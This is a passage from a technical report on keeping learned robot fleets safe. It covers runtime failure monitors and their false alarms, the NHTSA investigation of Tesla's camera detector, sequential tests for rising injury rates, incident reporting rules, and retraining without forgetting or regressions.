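These are averages over five target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%, so a monitor that met its targets would average at most 15%. ReAP exceeded that on OpenVLA, probably because it has two thresholds, each set separately at the target rate. Crossing either one triggers an alarm, so the combined rate can be up to twice the target. The maker could correct this by halving the target for each threshold, but the monitor would then miss more failures.

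STAC's 79% is so far above the target that its threshold evidently did not suit these runs. This result is weak evidence against the idea behind STAC, because Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and π0 generates movements differently from the policies on which Agia tested STAC. Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 66.5% for STAC on OpenVLA, which is better than guessing but well below ReAP's 77% in the other comparison.

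The early alarms also need caution, because an alarm counts as correct if the run later fails, even if nothing had gone wrong when the alarm came. A monitor that interrupts 27% of successful runs would also catch about 27% of failures by chance. Some very early alarms may identify a difficult starting position, which helps in deciding whether to attempt the task, rather than a mistake.

An alarm time given as a fraction of a run is also not enough to tell whether the robot has time to react. One of the example robots, moving at 1.5 m/s with new brakes, needs 0.7 s to stop, so an alarm 0.5 s before a collision comes too late. ReAP has run on a real robot in three handling tasks and added little computation, but stopping distance still depends on the machine and its load.

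All these studies also define failure as not completing the task. A robot that swings a box past somebody's head and then puts it on the shelf has succeeded by that definition, so its run would go into the calibration set as an example of normal behaviour. For the example fleet, the maker would have to label dangerous runs separately, and dangerous runs are much rarer than dropped boxes.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

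If each of the 1,000 example robots successfully completes 200 tasks a day, a 5% false-alarm rate across those 200,000 runs produces 10,000 false alarms a day. If a remote operator spends two minutes on each, that takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. At ReAP's false-alarm rate on OpenVLA, there would be about 54,000 false alarms a day.

Suppose that another 2,000 tasks a day fail, and the monitor detects 80% of them. The operators then receive 1,600 genuine alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about six alarms in seven are false. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly and check less carefully, so the monitor's real detection rate would probably be lower than its measured one.

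The maker can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 200 false alarms a day. Setting the threshold for that rate requires 999 successful runs, which the fleet completes within minutes. But a higher threshold also misses more failures, and the lowest target rate in Liu and colleagues' comparison was 5%. We don't know how many failures these monitors would still detect at 0.1%, and for a large fleet that figure matters more than any in the table.

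When the monitor's score is high, the robot could first pause its arm for a second, take new images and plan again, and call a person only if the score stays high. If pausing resolved nine in ten false alarms, operators would handle the remaining 1,000 a day. The pause should be a controlled stop through the ordinary motor software, since repeated emergency stops would wear the brakes. The safety-rated layer must still be able to stop the robot independently, whatever the monitor's score.

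After a pause, the robot continues from a situation that does not occur in uninterrupted calibration runs, so its scores may no longer fit the threshold. The maker therefore has to collect the calibration runs with pauses switched on.

### When conditions change

The false-alarm guarantee depends on the new run coming from the same source as the calibration runs. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change the probabilities. Drift breaks this condition. Suppose a warehouse installs shinier flooring and 20% of successful runs now exceed the old threshold. Across the fleet, that would cause 40,000 false alarms a day, which operators would notice. If the change instead lowered the scores of failing runs, the monitor would stop flagging them, and operators might conclude that the robots were working well.

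When Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, its success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Their best probe scored 0.972 at distinguishing steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps, meaning that it ranked a random step near failure above a random earlier one about 97% of the time. A simpler measure, how much OpenVLA's chosen movement varied when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496, no better than chance.

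The same probe scored only 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, which is roughly what would happen if a camera moved in its mount. Even the 0.972 overstates the probe's performance, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren accept that this result shows a difference visible in hindsight and does not establish that the probe can predict failures in new runs. Their labels also covered only the last 15 steps before a failure, so a probe that matched them perfectly would give 15 steps of warning.

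New tasks cause similar losses in accuracy. Park and colleagues tested several monitors that flag runs that differ from past successful ones. On OpenVLA, the best monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 75.8% on familiar tasks to 63.9% on unfamiliar ones, and another's fell from 67.0% to 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Recalibration, or collecting new successful runs and recalculating the threshold, restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection of failures. If the new floor raises the scores of successful runs but not those of failing ones, many failures will score below the new threshold. Recalibration can also hide wear. A robot that compensates for a sagging shoulder still completes its tasks, so recalibration treats its strained movements as normal.

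Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare the monitor for changes in advance. Their method, SAFECAST, adds distracting objects or rewords the instruction, then runs the policy again. These extra runs, called contrast sets, go into both the probe's training data and the calibration data. They tested the method on a real Franka arm and in the LIBERO simulator, under conditions that differed from those in SAFE's original data.

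| Test | SAFE | Contrast sets in calibration only | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.327 | 0.438 | 0.447 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.594 | 0.678 | 0.801 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.263 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.550 | 0.658 | 0.666 |

The figures measure how well the monitor separates failed from successful runs across nine threshold settings. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0, so 0.5 is not chance level, and the table is useful only for comparing the three methods. SAFECAST did better in every test. In three of the four tests, changing only the calibration runs gave at least two-thirds of the gain, so a maker can get much of the benefit without retraining the probe.

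The improvement started from a low base. SAFECAST's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures detected, was 0.54 on the real arm with π0. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the constant alarm by 0.81 to 0.77. Contrast sets also cover only the changes that somebody thought to include.

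Each software release also changes the policy that the monitor watches. SAFE's probe was trained on the activations of one network, and the same activations may mean something else in the next version. The maker of the example fleet would probably have to retrain and recalibrate such a probe 13 times a year. ReAP's detector uses camera images instead of activations, so it may transfer better between versions, but its threshold still needs checking if the new policy moves the robot differently. These are inferences from the designs, since the studies kept each policy fixed.

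### Tesla's camera degradation detector

The clearest public evidence about a monitor in a large fleet comes from a US investigation of Tesla. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes the car while the driver supervises. It detects the road ahead only with cameras, which glare, fog or dust can make nearly useless. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), introduced a degradation detector at the same time. This software is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time to take over.

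NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes. It eventually counted nine, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software's detector for impaired cameras missed common conditions that impaired them, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

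Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. Estimating the risk per mile from the nine crashes would also require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

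On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original, and is examining six more incidents that may be related.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the information needed to judge a runtime monitor, including the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, the thresholds and the reasons for changing them, and the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had given up by reducing false detections that made cars brake unnecessarily. As with the example fleet's 10,000 alarms, a change that makes the system less annoying may also make it miss more real hazards.

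Another question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a perfect detector would not help a driver who did not notice the alert. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras, and NHTSA has asked for the tests supporting that claim.

If a general-purpose robot's monitor depends on the same camera as its policy, both can fail at the same moment and for the same reason, so the maker should test the monitor with that camera dazzled, dirty or partly covered. The example robots also have a laser scanner that could still stop them without waiting for a driver to react. They may therefore have fewer accidents when the camera fails, but this is only an inference, and a scanner cannot fully replace a camera.

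Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on false braking and the design of the alerts. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

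## Detecting a change in risk across a fleet

A runtime monitor checks one robot during one task. To find out whether the whole fleet has become more likely to hurt people, operators have to count incidents and divide by the hours the robots ran. Serious injuries are so rare that detecting even a doubling of the risk this way takes years. Operators can get an answer within days by counting more frequent warning events instead, but that answer is reliable only if the same fraction of those events still leads to injuries.

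### What a year without injuries shows

Engineers usually start from the Poisson model, which assumes that incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour and the fleet runs for n hours, the expected number of incidents is μ = λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup>μ<sup>k</sup> / k!

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e<sup>−λn</sup>. After n hours without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that would produce no incidents only 5% of the time. Solving e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier estimate for Figure's robots at BMW uses it.

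Suppose the example fleet has been causing one serious injury per million hours, or two a year. If it then runs for a year (2 million hours) without one, the upper limit on the rate is 1.5 per million hours, so the risk could still have risen by half. A single version of the policy runs for only about 154,000 hours, and a clean record over that time is compatible with a rate 19 times the old one.

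The model assumes that the incident rate is constant and that incidents are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions. If one slippery warehouse floor causes four collisions in a week, the fleet's count will vary more than the model predicts, and a test based on the model will raise too many false alarms. The same paper discusses software reliability growth models, which assume that failures decline as developers fix bugs and extrapolate that decline. These models can occasionally be badly wrong even for a system they usually fit. They also seem a poor choice for a policy that the maker replaces every four weeks, since any version may introduce a regression.

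### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose an update doubles the injury rate. The operator knows the old rate, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. This takes about 9 million hours of operation. At the old rate, the operator would expect nine injuries in that time and have only a 4% chance of seeing 15 or more, so 15 injuries trigger an alarm. At the doubled rate, the operator would expect 18 injuries and have a 79% chance of seeing at least 15.

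The example fleet needs 4.5 years to run 9 million hours. By then the robots will have seriously injured about 18 people, nine more than at the old rate. A bigger change can be detected sooner. If the rate rises tenfold, two injuries within 350,000 hours, or nine weeks of fleet operation, are enough for an alarm.

Even nine weeks is more than twice the four weeks that each version is in use. At the old rate, an average of about 0.15 serious injuries would occur during those four weeks (0.17 if the maker releases once a calendar month). A version that doubles the risk has a 73% chance of causing no serious injuries before it is replaced. The operator can therefore learn something from injury counts about the average risk of 58 successive versions, but almost nothing about the risk of any one of them.

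The alternative is to count a precursor, an event that happens more often than injuries and occasionally leads to one. For the example fleet, this could be a close approach, in which the arm moves quickly within 10 cm of a person. If this happens once per 1,000 hours, the same test needs 9,000 hours. The fleet runs about 5,500 hours a day, so the test would take less than two days.

### Checking the count every day

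The test above allows one check, after 9 million hours, but an operator will look at the count every week or every day, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that repeating an ordinary test until it rejects will eventually produce a rejection, even if nothing has changed. In their simulation, repeated ordinary tests raised 654 false alarms, compared with 37 for a test designed for continuous checking.

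Such a design is called a sequential test. It demands stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole period stays below 5%. Vaccine safety researchers have used one for years. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the version that the US Vaccine Safety Datalink runs on weekly data. At each look, the analyst compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected at the old rate, μ. If c is larger, the analyst calculates

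LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

This statistic is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the best-fitting higher rate than under the old rate. The alarm sounds when the statistic reaches a critical value, which the analyst has to fix in advance. That value depends on how long the surveillance may last and on the minimum number of events required before an alarm.

If the test runs for at most 10 million hours and needs at least ten injuries to raise an alarm, the critical value for the example fleet is 2.28. After 5 million hours, ten injuries give a test statistic of 1.93, which is too low for an alarm, while 11 give 2.67, which is high enough. If the injury rate has doubled, this test has the same 80% chance of detecting the change as the single check. When it detects the change, it takes 5.03 million hours on average, or two and a half years instead of four and a half.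 However, the operator may have to keep counting injuries for 10 million hours instead of 9 million.

Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events. The table shows their results for six events, applied to the example fleet. The test on injuries may run for 20 million hours, the fleet's whole ten-year life. The test on close approaches may run for 200,000 hours, long enough to cover one version.

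| New rate compared with the old | Chance that injuries trigger an alarm within ten years | Average wait, counting injuries | Average wait, counting close approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 53% | 4.5 years | 5.6 days |
| 2 times | 95% | 3.3 years | 1.7 days |
| 3 times | over 99% | 16 months | 13 hours |
| 10 times | over 99% | under 4 months | 3 hours |

The waits are averages over the cases in which an alarm sounds. If the operator restarts the close-approach test with each new version, 13 times a year, it should also expect a false alarm about every 18 months.

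The mathematics works for any product. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) assesses sequential testing as a way to reduce the road driving needed to validate automated cars. But robots may lack a known baseline. Vaccine researchers can estimate one from health records, as *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* did with background rates of illness. A new kind of robot has no such records, and its own past rate may have depended on the season or the customer.

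Lindon and Malek avoid the problem by running the old and new software at the same time and comparing only their shares of the events. If the new version accounts for a share ρ of the running hours, and its incident rate is r times the old version's, the probability that the next incident comes from the new version is

θ = ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ)

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 robots run the new version. If it is as safe as the old one, 20% of close approaches will come from those robots. If it doubles the rate of close approaches, 33% will. A busy December raises the counts for both versions but doesn't change these shares. Using a standard approximation, I estimate that telling 33% from 20% takes about 60 close approaches, or nine to ten days.

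The wait is longer than two days because the operator is estimating the old rate at the same time and only a fifth of the fleet runs the new version.

Lindon and Malek report that an internet streaming company used this method on a new release of its app. The company counted successful video starts under each version, and in less than a second the test detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices. A fleet operator could likewise count completed tasks, though this count would include tasks completed dangerously. The operator must also choose at random which robots get the new version, because a version sent first to the quietest warehouses will look safer than it is.

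### Tying a precursor to a safety claim

A count of close approaches is useful only if safety engineers have decided beforehand what it means. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators to link this argument to data from machines in service. Under the standard's definition, as given in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an indicator compares a measurement from real use with a threshold to determine whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds.

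For the example fleet, the claim might be that the arm makes a close approach no more than once per 1,000 hours. The metric is the measured rate, and the threshold is one per 1,000 hours. If the rate is above the threshold, the claim is false, and the maker has to correct the robot or the argument even if nobody has been hurt. A dashboard figure for close approaches is a safety performance indicator only if it has a threshold and a claim depends on it. Because the rate can briefly exceed the threshold by chance, the maker also needs a sequential test to decide when the excess is real.

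*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also connects the indicators to the risk model behind the safety case, using the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. The risk model sets out how hazards could lead to accidents and which safeguards are meant to prevent them, so a measurement of one safeguard changes the estimated risk of an accident. In a warehouse, a rise in close approaches would then change the estimate of injuries as well as breach a threshold. That estimate depends on the model being right about what happens after a close approach.

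### When a precursor stops predicting harm

The injury rate is the precursor rate multiplied by the share of precursors that end in injury. In the example fleet, one close approach per 1,000 hours and one serious injury per 1,000 close approaches give one serious injury per million hours. An update can change both the rate of close approaches and the share that end in serious injury.

| | Old version | New version |
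|---|---|---|
| Close approaches per 1,000 hours | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share that cause a serious injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Serious injuries per million hours | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the new version keeps the arm clear of people more often but moves it faster. The operator sees within days that close approaches have fallen by half, but may not discover for years that injuries have doubled. The operator can check the second row directly only by waiting for injuries, so using the precursor has not removed the original problem. At the example fleet's old rate, Agility's Digit robots would have had 0.065 expected injuries in their 65,000 logged hours, far too few to measure such a share.

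The operator can reduce the danger by recording how severe each close approach was. The force of a collision depends on the arm's speed and mass whichever network controls it, so a log of speed and distance would have revealed the faster arm on the first day. The operator can also count events closer to injury, such as light contact with a person. If these happen once per 50,000 hours, the single-check test for a doubling needs 450,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. That is slow for a fleet with releases every four weeks, but much faster than waiting for injuries. These measures are inferred from arithmetic and physics, and only data from real fleets can show how well such events predict harm.

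The method for counting precursors also has to stay the same from one policy version to the next. If the policy's own perception detects close approaches, a version that misses hands will record fewer close approaches. Alarms from each robot's runtime monitor have a similar weakness when the maker retrains the monitor for each version. A laser scanner in the safety-rated layer is a better counter because policy updates don't change it.

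A change in how events are recorded can look like a change in risk. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of sequential testing on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect more seizures after the older, whole-cell vaccine, but the data seemed to show fewer. Recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over time, most likely because the clinics had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. Similarly, a robot maker that improves its logging in the same update as its policy could mistake better recording for a more dangerous policy.

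### Who has to report incidents

A regulator can detect a change in risk only if it receives reports. The most specific reporting duty applies to driverless cars in the United States. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named makers and operators to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They have five days to report a crash in which somebody is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an air bag goes off. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow.

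Companies must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. This duty begins when a company hears an allegation, even if it hasn't verified it, and late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Reporting rules differ for other products. US medical device makers report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also requires reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. For robots at work, the employer must report injuries to OSHA. For household robots, companies report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they have information suggesting a dangerous defect.

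| Product in the United States | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Makers and operators that NHTSA names | Crashes, by severity | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month |
| Medical devices | Makers | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Workplace robots | The injured person's employer | Deaths; hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
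| Household robots | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Evidence of a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk | 24 hours |

The workplace rule has the shortest deadline but is badly suited to finding a fault in a fleet. If the example robots are spread across 40 warehouses, with 25 in each, a warehouse would average one serious injury every 20 years at the old rate. No employer could recognise a pattern from that, and the rule does not require employers to send their reports to the robot's maker. The medical device rule would suit general-purpose robots better because a malfunction report is a kind of precursor, but it covers only products with a medical purpose, such as surgical robots, and so excludes warehouse robots.

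New international rules for driverless vehicles put more weight on data collected in service. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it after deployment (UN News, 2026). A GlobalAutoRegs session record describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Extending that approach to warehouse or household robots would need separate legislation.

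NHTSA has kept its own order narrower. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), the agency rejected suggestions that companies should report near misses or total fleet mileage, citing the extra burden. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't meant for like-for-like comparisons between technologies, and it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. That helps when a few crashes already look suspicious, but not when the crash rate rises gradually, because the rise becomes visible only after dividing crashes by mileage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be an opportunity to reconsider.

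Outsiders see even less because companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, outsiders can't check whether crashes rose after an update. Trends that span June 2025 also need care, because an amendment that month changed which crashes count, and NHTSA now sorts them by the system engaged before the crash instead of the system installed in the car.

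### Public registers and the missing hours

Several organisations collect reports of robot incidents from public sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that a humanoid, probably a Unitree G1, reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang, with no clear barriers between the robot and the children. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) covers a Unitree robot that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Hubei, knocking out four of her teeth. A register makes it easy to spot such similarities, and two similar injuries in different provinces are a good reason to keep children away from these shows.

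The Machine Record, a register of cases involving commercial robots, links each case to its sources, keeps saved copies of many of them, and publishes replies from the companies involved. Its evidence is often second-hand. For example, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, on whether Waymo's software fix kept its cars from passing stopped school buses, relies on three press articles and links to no NHTSA document. Registers built this way also over-represent incidents that somebody filmed, such as a kick in front of an audience, and may miss others, such as a crushed finger in a warehouse.

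A register can't be used to calculate an injury rate from the two kicks without a figure for how many hours such robots have performed near the public. Two injuries in 50,000 hours would be 40 per million hours, while two in a million hours would be two per million. The missing figure also prevents comparisons between makers, versions and years.

Even rough exposure data makes it possible to estimate a crash rate for driverless taxis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes reported to NHTSA in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It estimates the mileage from Waymo's published totals at about 116 million miles, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million. That works out to between 5.0 and 6.5 crashes per million miles. Most of the crashes were probably minor, because NHTSA's reporting order sets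 a low threshold for damage.

The figures for single cities are much less certain, because the paper divides the recent miles between cities according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. This gives too few recent miles to a city where the service has grown quickly, which makes its crash rate look too high. The estimated rates are 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. If Austin's true mileage was double the estimate, its rate would fall to 5.1, and the gap between the two cities would shrink by about 70%.

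Growth also distorts comparisons over time. Waymo's planned expansion could multiply its crash count by five even if each mile stays as safe as it is now. Humanoid makers are growing at a similar pace, and their shipment figures can't be used to correct for it. Makers could easily supply the running hours needed, since robots already log them. For the example fleet, the maker would need to publish the hours each version ran, which is 13 figures a year, and the incidents that happened under each version.

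## Making and testing a corrected policy

In conventional software, an engineer can edit a faulty rule without changing the others. A learned policy stores all its skills in the same weights, so retraining it to correct one behaviour can damage others. The maker therefore has to test the new version on everything the old one did well. Detecting a difference in performance between two good policies can take hundreds of trials.

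### From a logged failure to a release candidate

Suppose a worker in a warehouse reaches between two shelves, and the scanner on one of the example robots records that the robot came close to the worker's forearm. Engineers first try to reproduce the fault by running the logged camera images through the same version of the policy and checking whether it commands the same movement. This tests only the first moment, because a different movement would have changed the images that followed. To test what happens next, they restage the scene with a dummy forearm and a robot of the same hardware revision.

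Many policies can produce different movements from the same image, so one safe run is weak evidence that a fault is fixed. If the fault appears in 5% of attempts, engineers need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After the correction, 59 safe attempts show only that the rate is probably below 5%.

Next, engineers need to find out what in the training data led to the movement. Agia uses influence functions, which estimate how the policy's performance would change if one demonstration counted for more or less in training. Engineers can then remove demonstrations that make the policy worse and see which kinds are missing. In this example, they would probably find few demonstrations with a forearm between shelves and have to record new ones.

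Failed runs also contain useful data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, built a system called ROBO-COP that cuts each run into skills and keeps those that worked, such as a good grip on a cup that the robot later dropped. One automated judge checks the code and logs, another checks the video, and both must accept a skill before it enters the training data. As in the studies of runtime monitors, a movement can count as a success here even if it was unsafe.

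Collecting data, retraining and testing may take weeks. In the meantime, the maker can add a rule to the safety-rated layer, such as one that halves the arm's speed whenever the scanner detects something new within reach. The scanner cannot tell a forearm from a carton, so the robots will slow down for cartons too. A slowed arm also lags behind the motions the policy planned, which the policy may handle badly, so engineers have to test the policy and the rule together.

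### Policies that learn from field experience

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used field experience to improve a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. Each round has three steps:

1. Robots attempt the task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and experts sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
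2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. Software uses its predictions before and after each movement to label the movement as good or bad. Expert corrections always count as good.
3. The policy trains on all the movements together with their labels. When the robot works, the software always supplies the "good" label, which steers the policy towards movements of that kind.

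On varied laundry and espresso tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour, and failures fell by about half. Physical Intelligence also targeted one specific fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

In box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but the number of boxes completed per hour fell in the first round and then improved strongly in the second. A company that released the policy after every round would have given its customers a slower robot until the second release.

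The training score subtracts a point for every step and a large penalty for failure. It does not account for people, so it rewards an arm for moving faster even when someone is nearby. A maker that used this method for the example fleet would have to add a penalty for close approaches and measure the arm's speed in each new version. This is an inference from the scoring rule, since the experiments did not measure safety around people.

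In each round, Amin and colleagues also retrained the original model on all the data so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. They found that this kept the policy from drifting over several rounds. ROBO-COP also starts again from the original model, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a new version can lose a skill that an earlier update added.

### Why correcting one behaviour alters others

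A model with only two weights is enough to show how this damage happens. Suppose it sets the height at which a gripper takes hold of a carton:

height = w₁ + w₂ × s

Here s is 1 for a shiny carton and 0 for a plain one. The old version has w₁ = 10 cm and w₂ = 0, so it grips every carton at 10 cm, which is right for plain cartons, but shiny ones need 14 cm. If engineers retrain the model only on shiny cartons, both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises both by 2 cm. The model then grips shiny cartons correctly at 14 cm but plain ones at 12 cm. If the training data also include plain cartons, training settles on w₁ = 10 cm and w₂ = 4 cm, which is right for both.

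Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting, and replay is their term for mixing old examples into new training. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both on real robot arms. They fine-tuned (trained further on new data) π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on five one-arm tasks in sequence. The table gives scores out of 100 after the last task, with partial credit for completed steps.

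| Task, in order of training | Trained on this task alone | In sequence, no replay | In sequence, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

With replay, about one in five training batches came from stored demonstrations of earlier tasks. A store one-tenth the size preserved the old skills almost as well. Using stored demonstrations half as often did more harm, lowering scores on earlier tasks by almost 9 points on average.

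Zhu and colleagues also found two problems that the carton example does not show. Training on one-arm tasks damaged two-arm skills because it taught the policy to suppress movement in the idle arm. They corrected this by replaying more often and using two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones. The second problem came from the software that scales each joint's movements to a standard range before training. If engineers recalculate the scaling from new data, the same network output produces a different physical movement. Keeping the scaling from the first task worked best.

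Simulated tests support using replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points without replay, and by at most about 8 with it. The models' resistance to forgetting therefore depends on replay. A little further training restored lost skills, so some of the underlying knowledge had survived.

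Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting. Without replay, however, their policies lost 81 points on one-arm tasks and 69 on two-arm tasks. These losses are close to the simulated range, although the scoring differs.

The main evidence against the need for replay is *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which found little or no forgetting without it. The policies in that study learned from their own attempts by reinforcement learning, and training changed only a small set of added weights. Zhu and colleagues object that both simulated studies calculated the range of movement from all the tasks in advance, which no maker can do for tasks that customers have not yet requested. Replay is the safer choice until somebody repeats the result on real robots without that advantage.

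Fine-tuning can also remove abilities that tests of movement do not measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a vision-language model only on robot data cut its score on POPE, a test of whether named objects appear in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score does not show whether it could still recognise objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging model weights after fine-tuning, without further training. A warehouse policy may need the general knowledge it had before fine-tuning when the robot encounters something its robot data never included.

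### When a better average hides new faults

Suppose the old version of the example policy passes 950 of 1,000 test scenes and the new version passes 960. The new version does better on average, but comparing the results scene by scene also shows whether it fails any scenes that the old version passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 930 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |

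The update corrected 30 failures and introduced 20, so the new version fails less often on average. It is still more dangerous than the old one if the corrected failures were dropped boxes and the new ones involve the robot hitting a person's forearm.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases, which is 2% in this example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead divides the number of negative flips by the number of errors the new model makes. This gives the share of errors that the update caused, which is half in this example.

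Retraining can cause flips even when engineers intend no change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each identified 78.3% of the pictures correctly, but on 10.4% of the pictures only one of the two was right. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the pictures.

To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues add a term to the error that training tries to minimise, a method they call focal distillation:

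total error = ordinary error + λ × Σ(α + βc<sub>i</sub>)d<sub>i</sub>

For each training example i, d<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the outputs of the old and new models, and c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. Training penalizes differences from the old model most heavily on examples the old model got right. On the ImageNet picture collection, this method cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut negative flips to 1.70% but required about 16 times as many weights.

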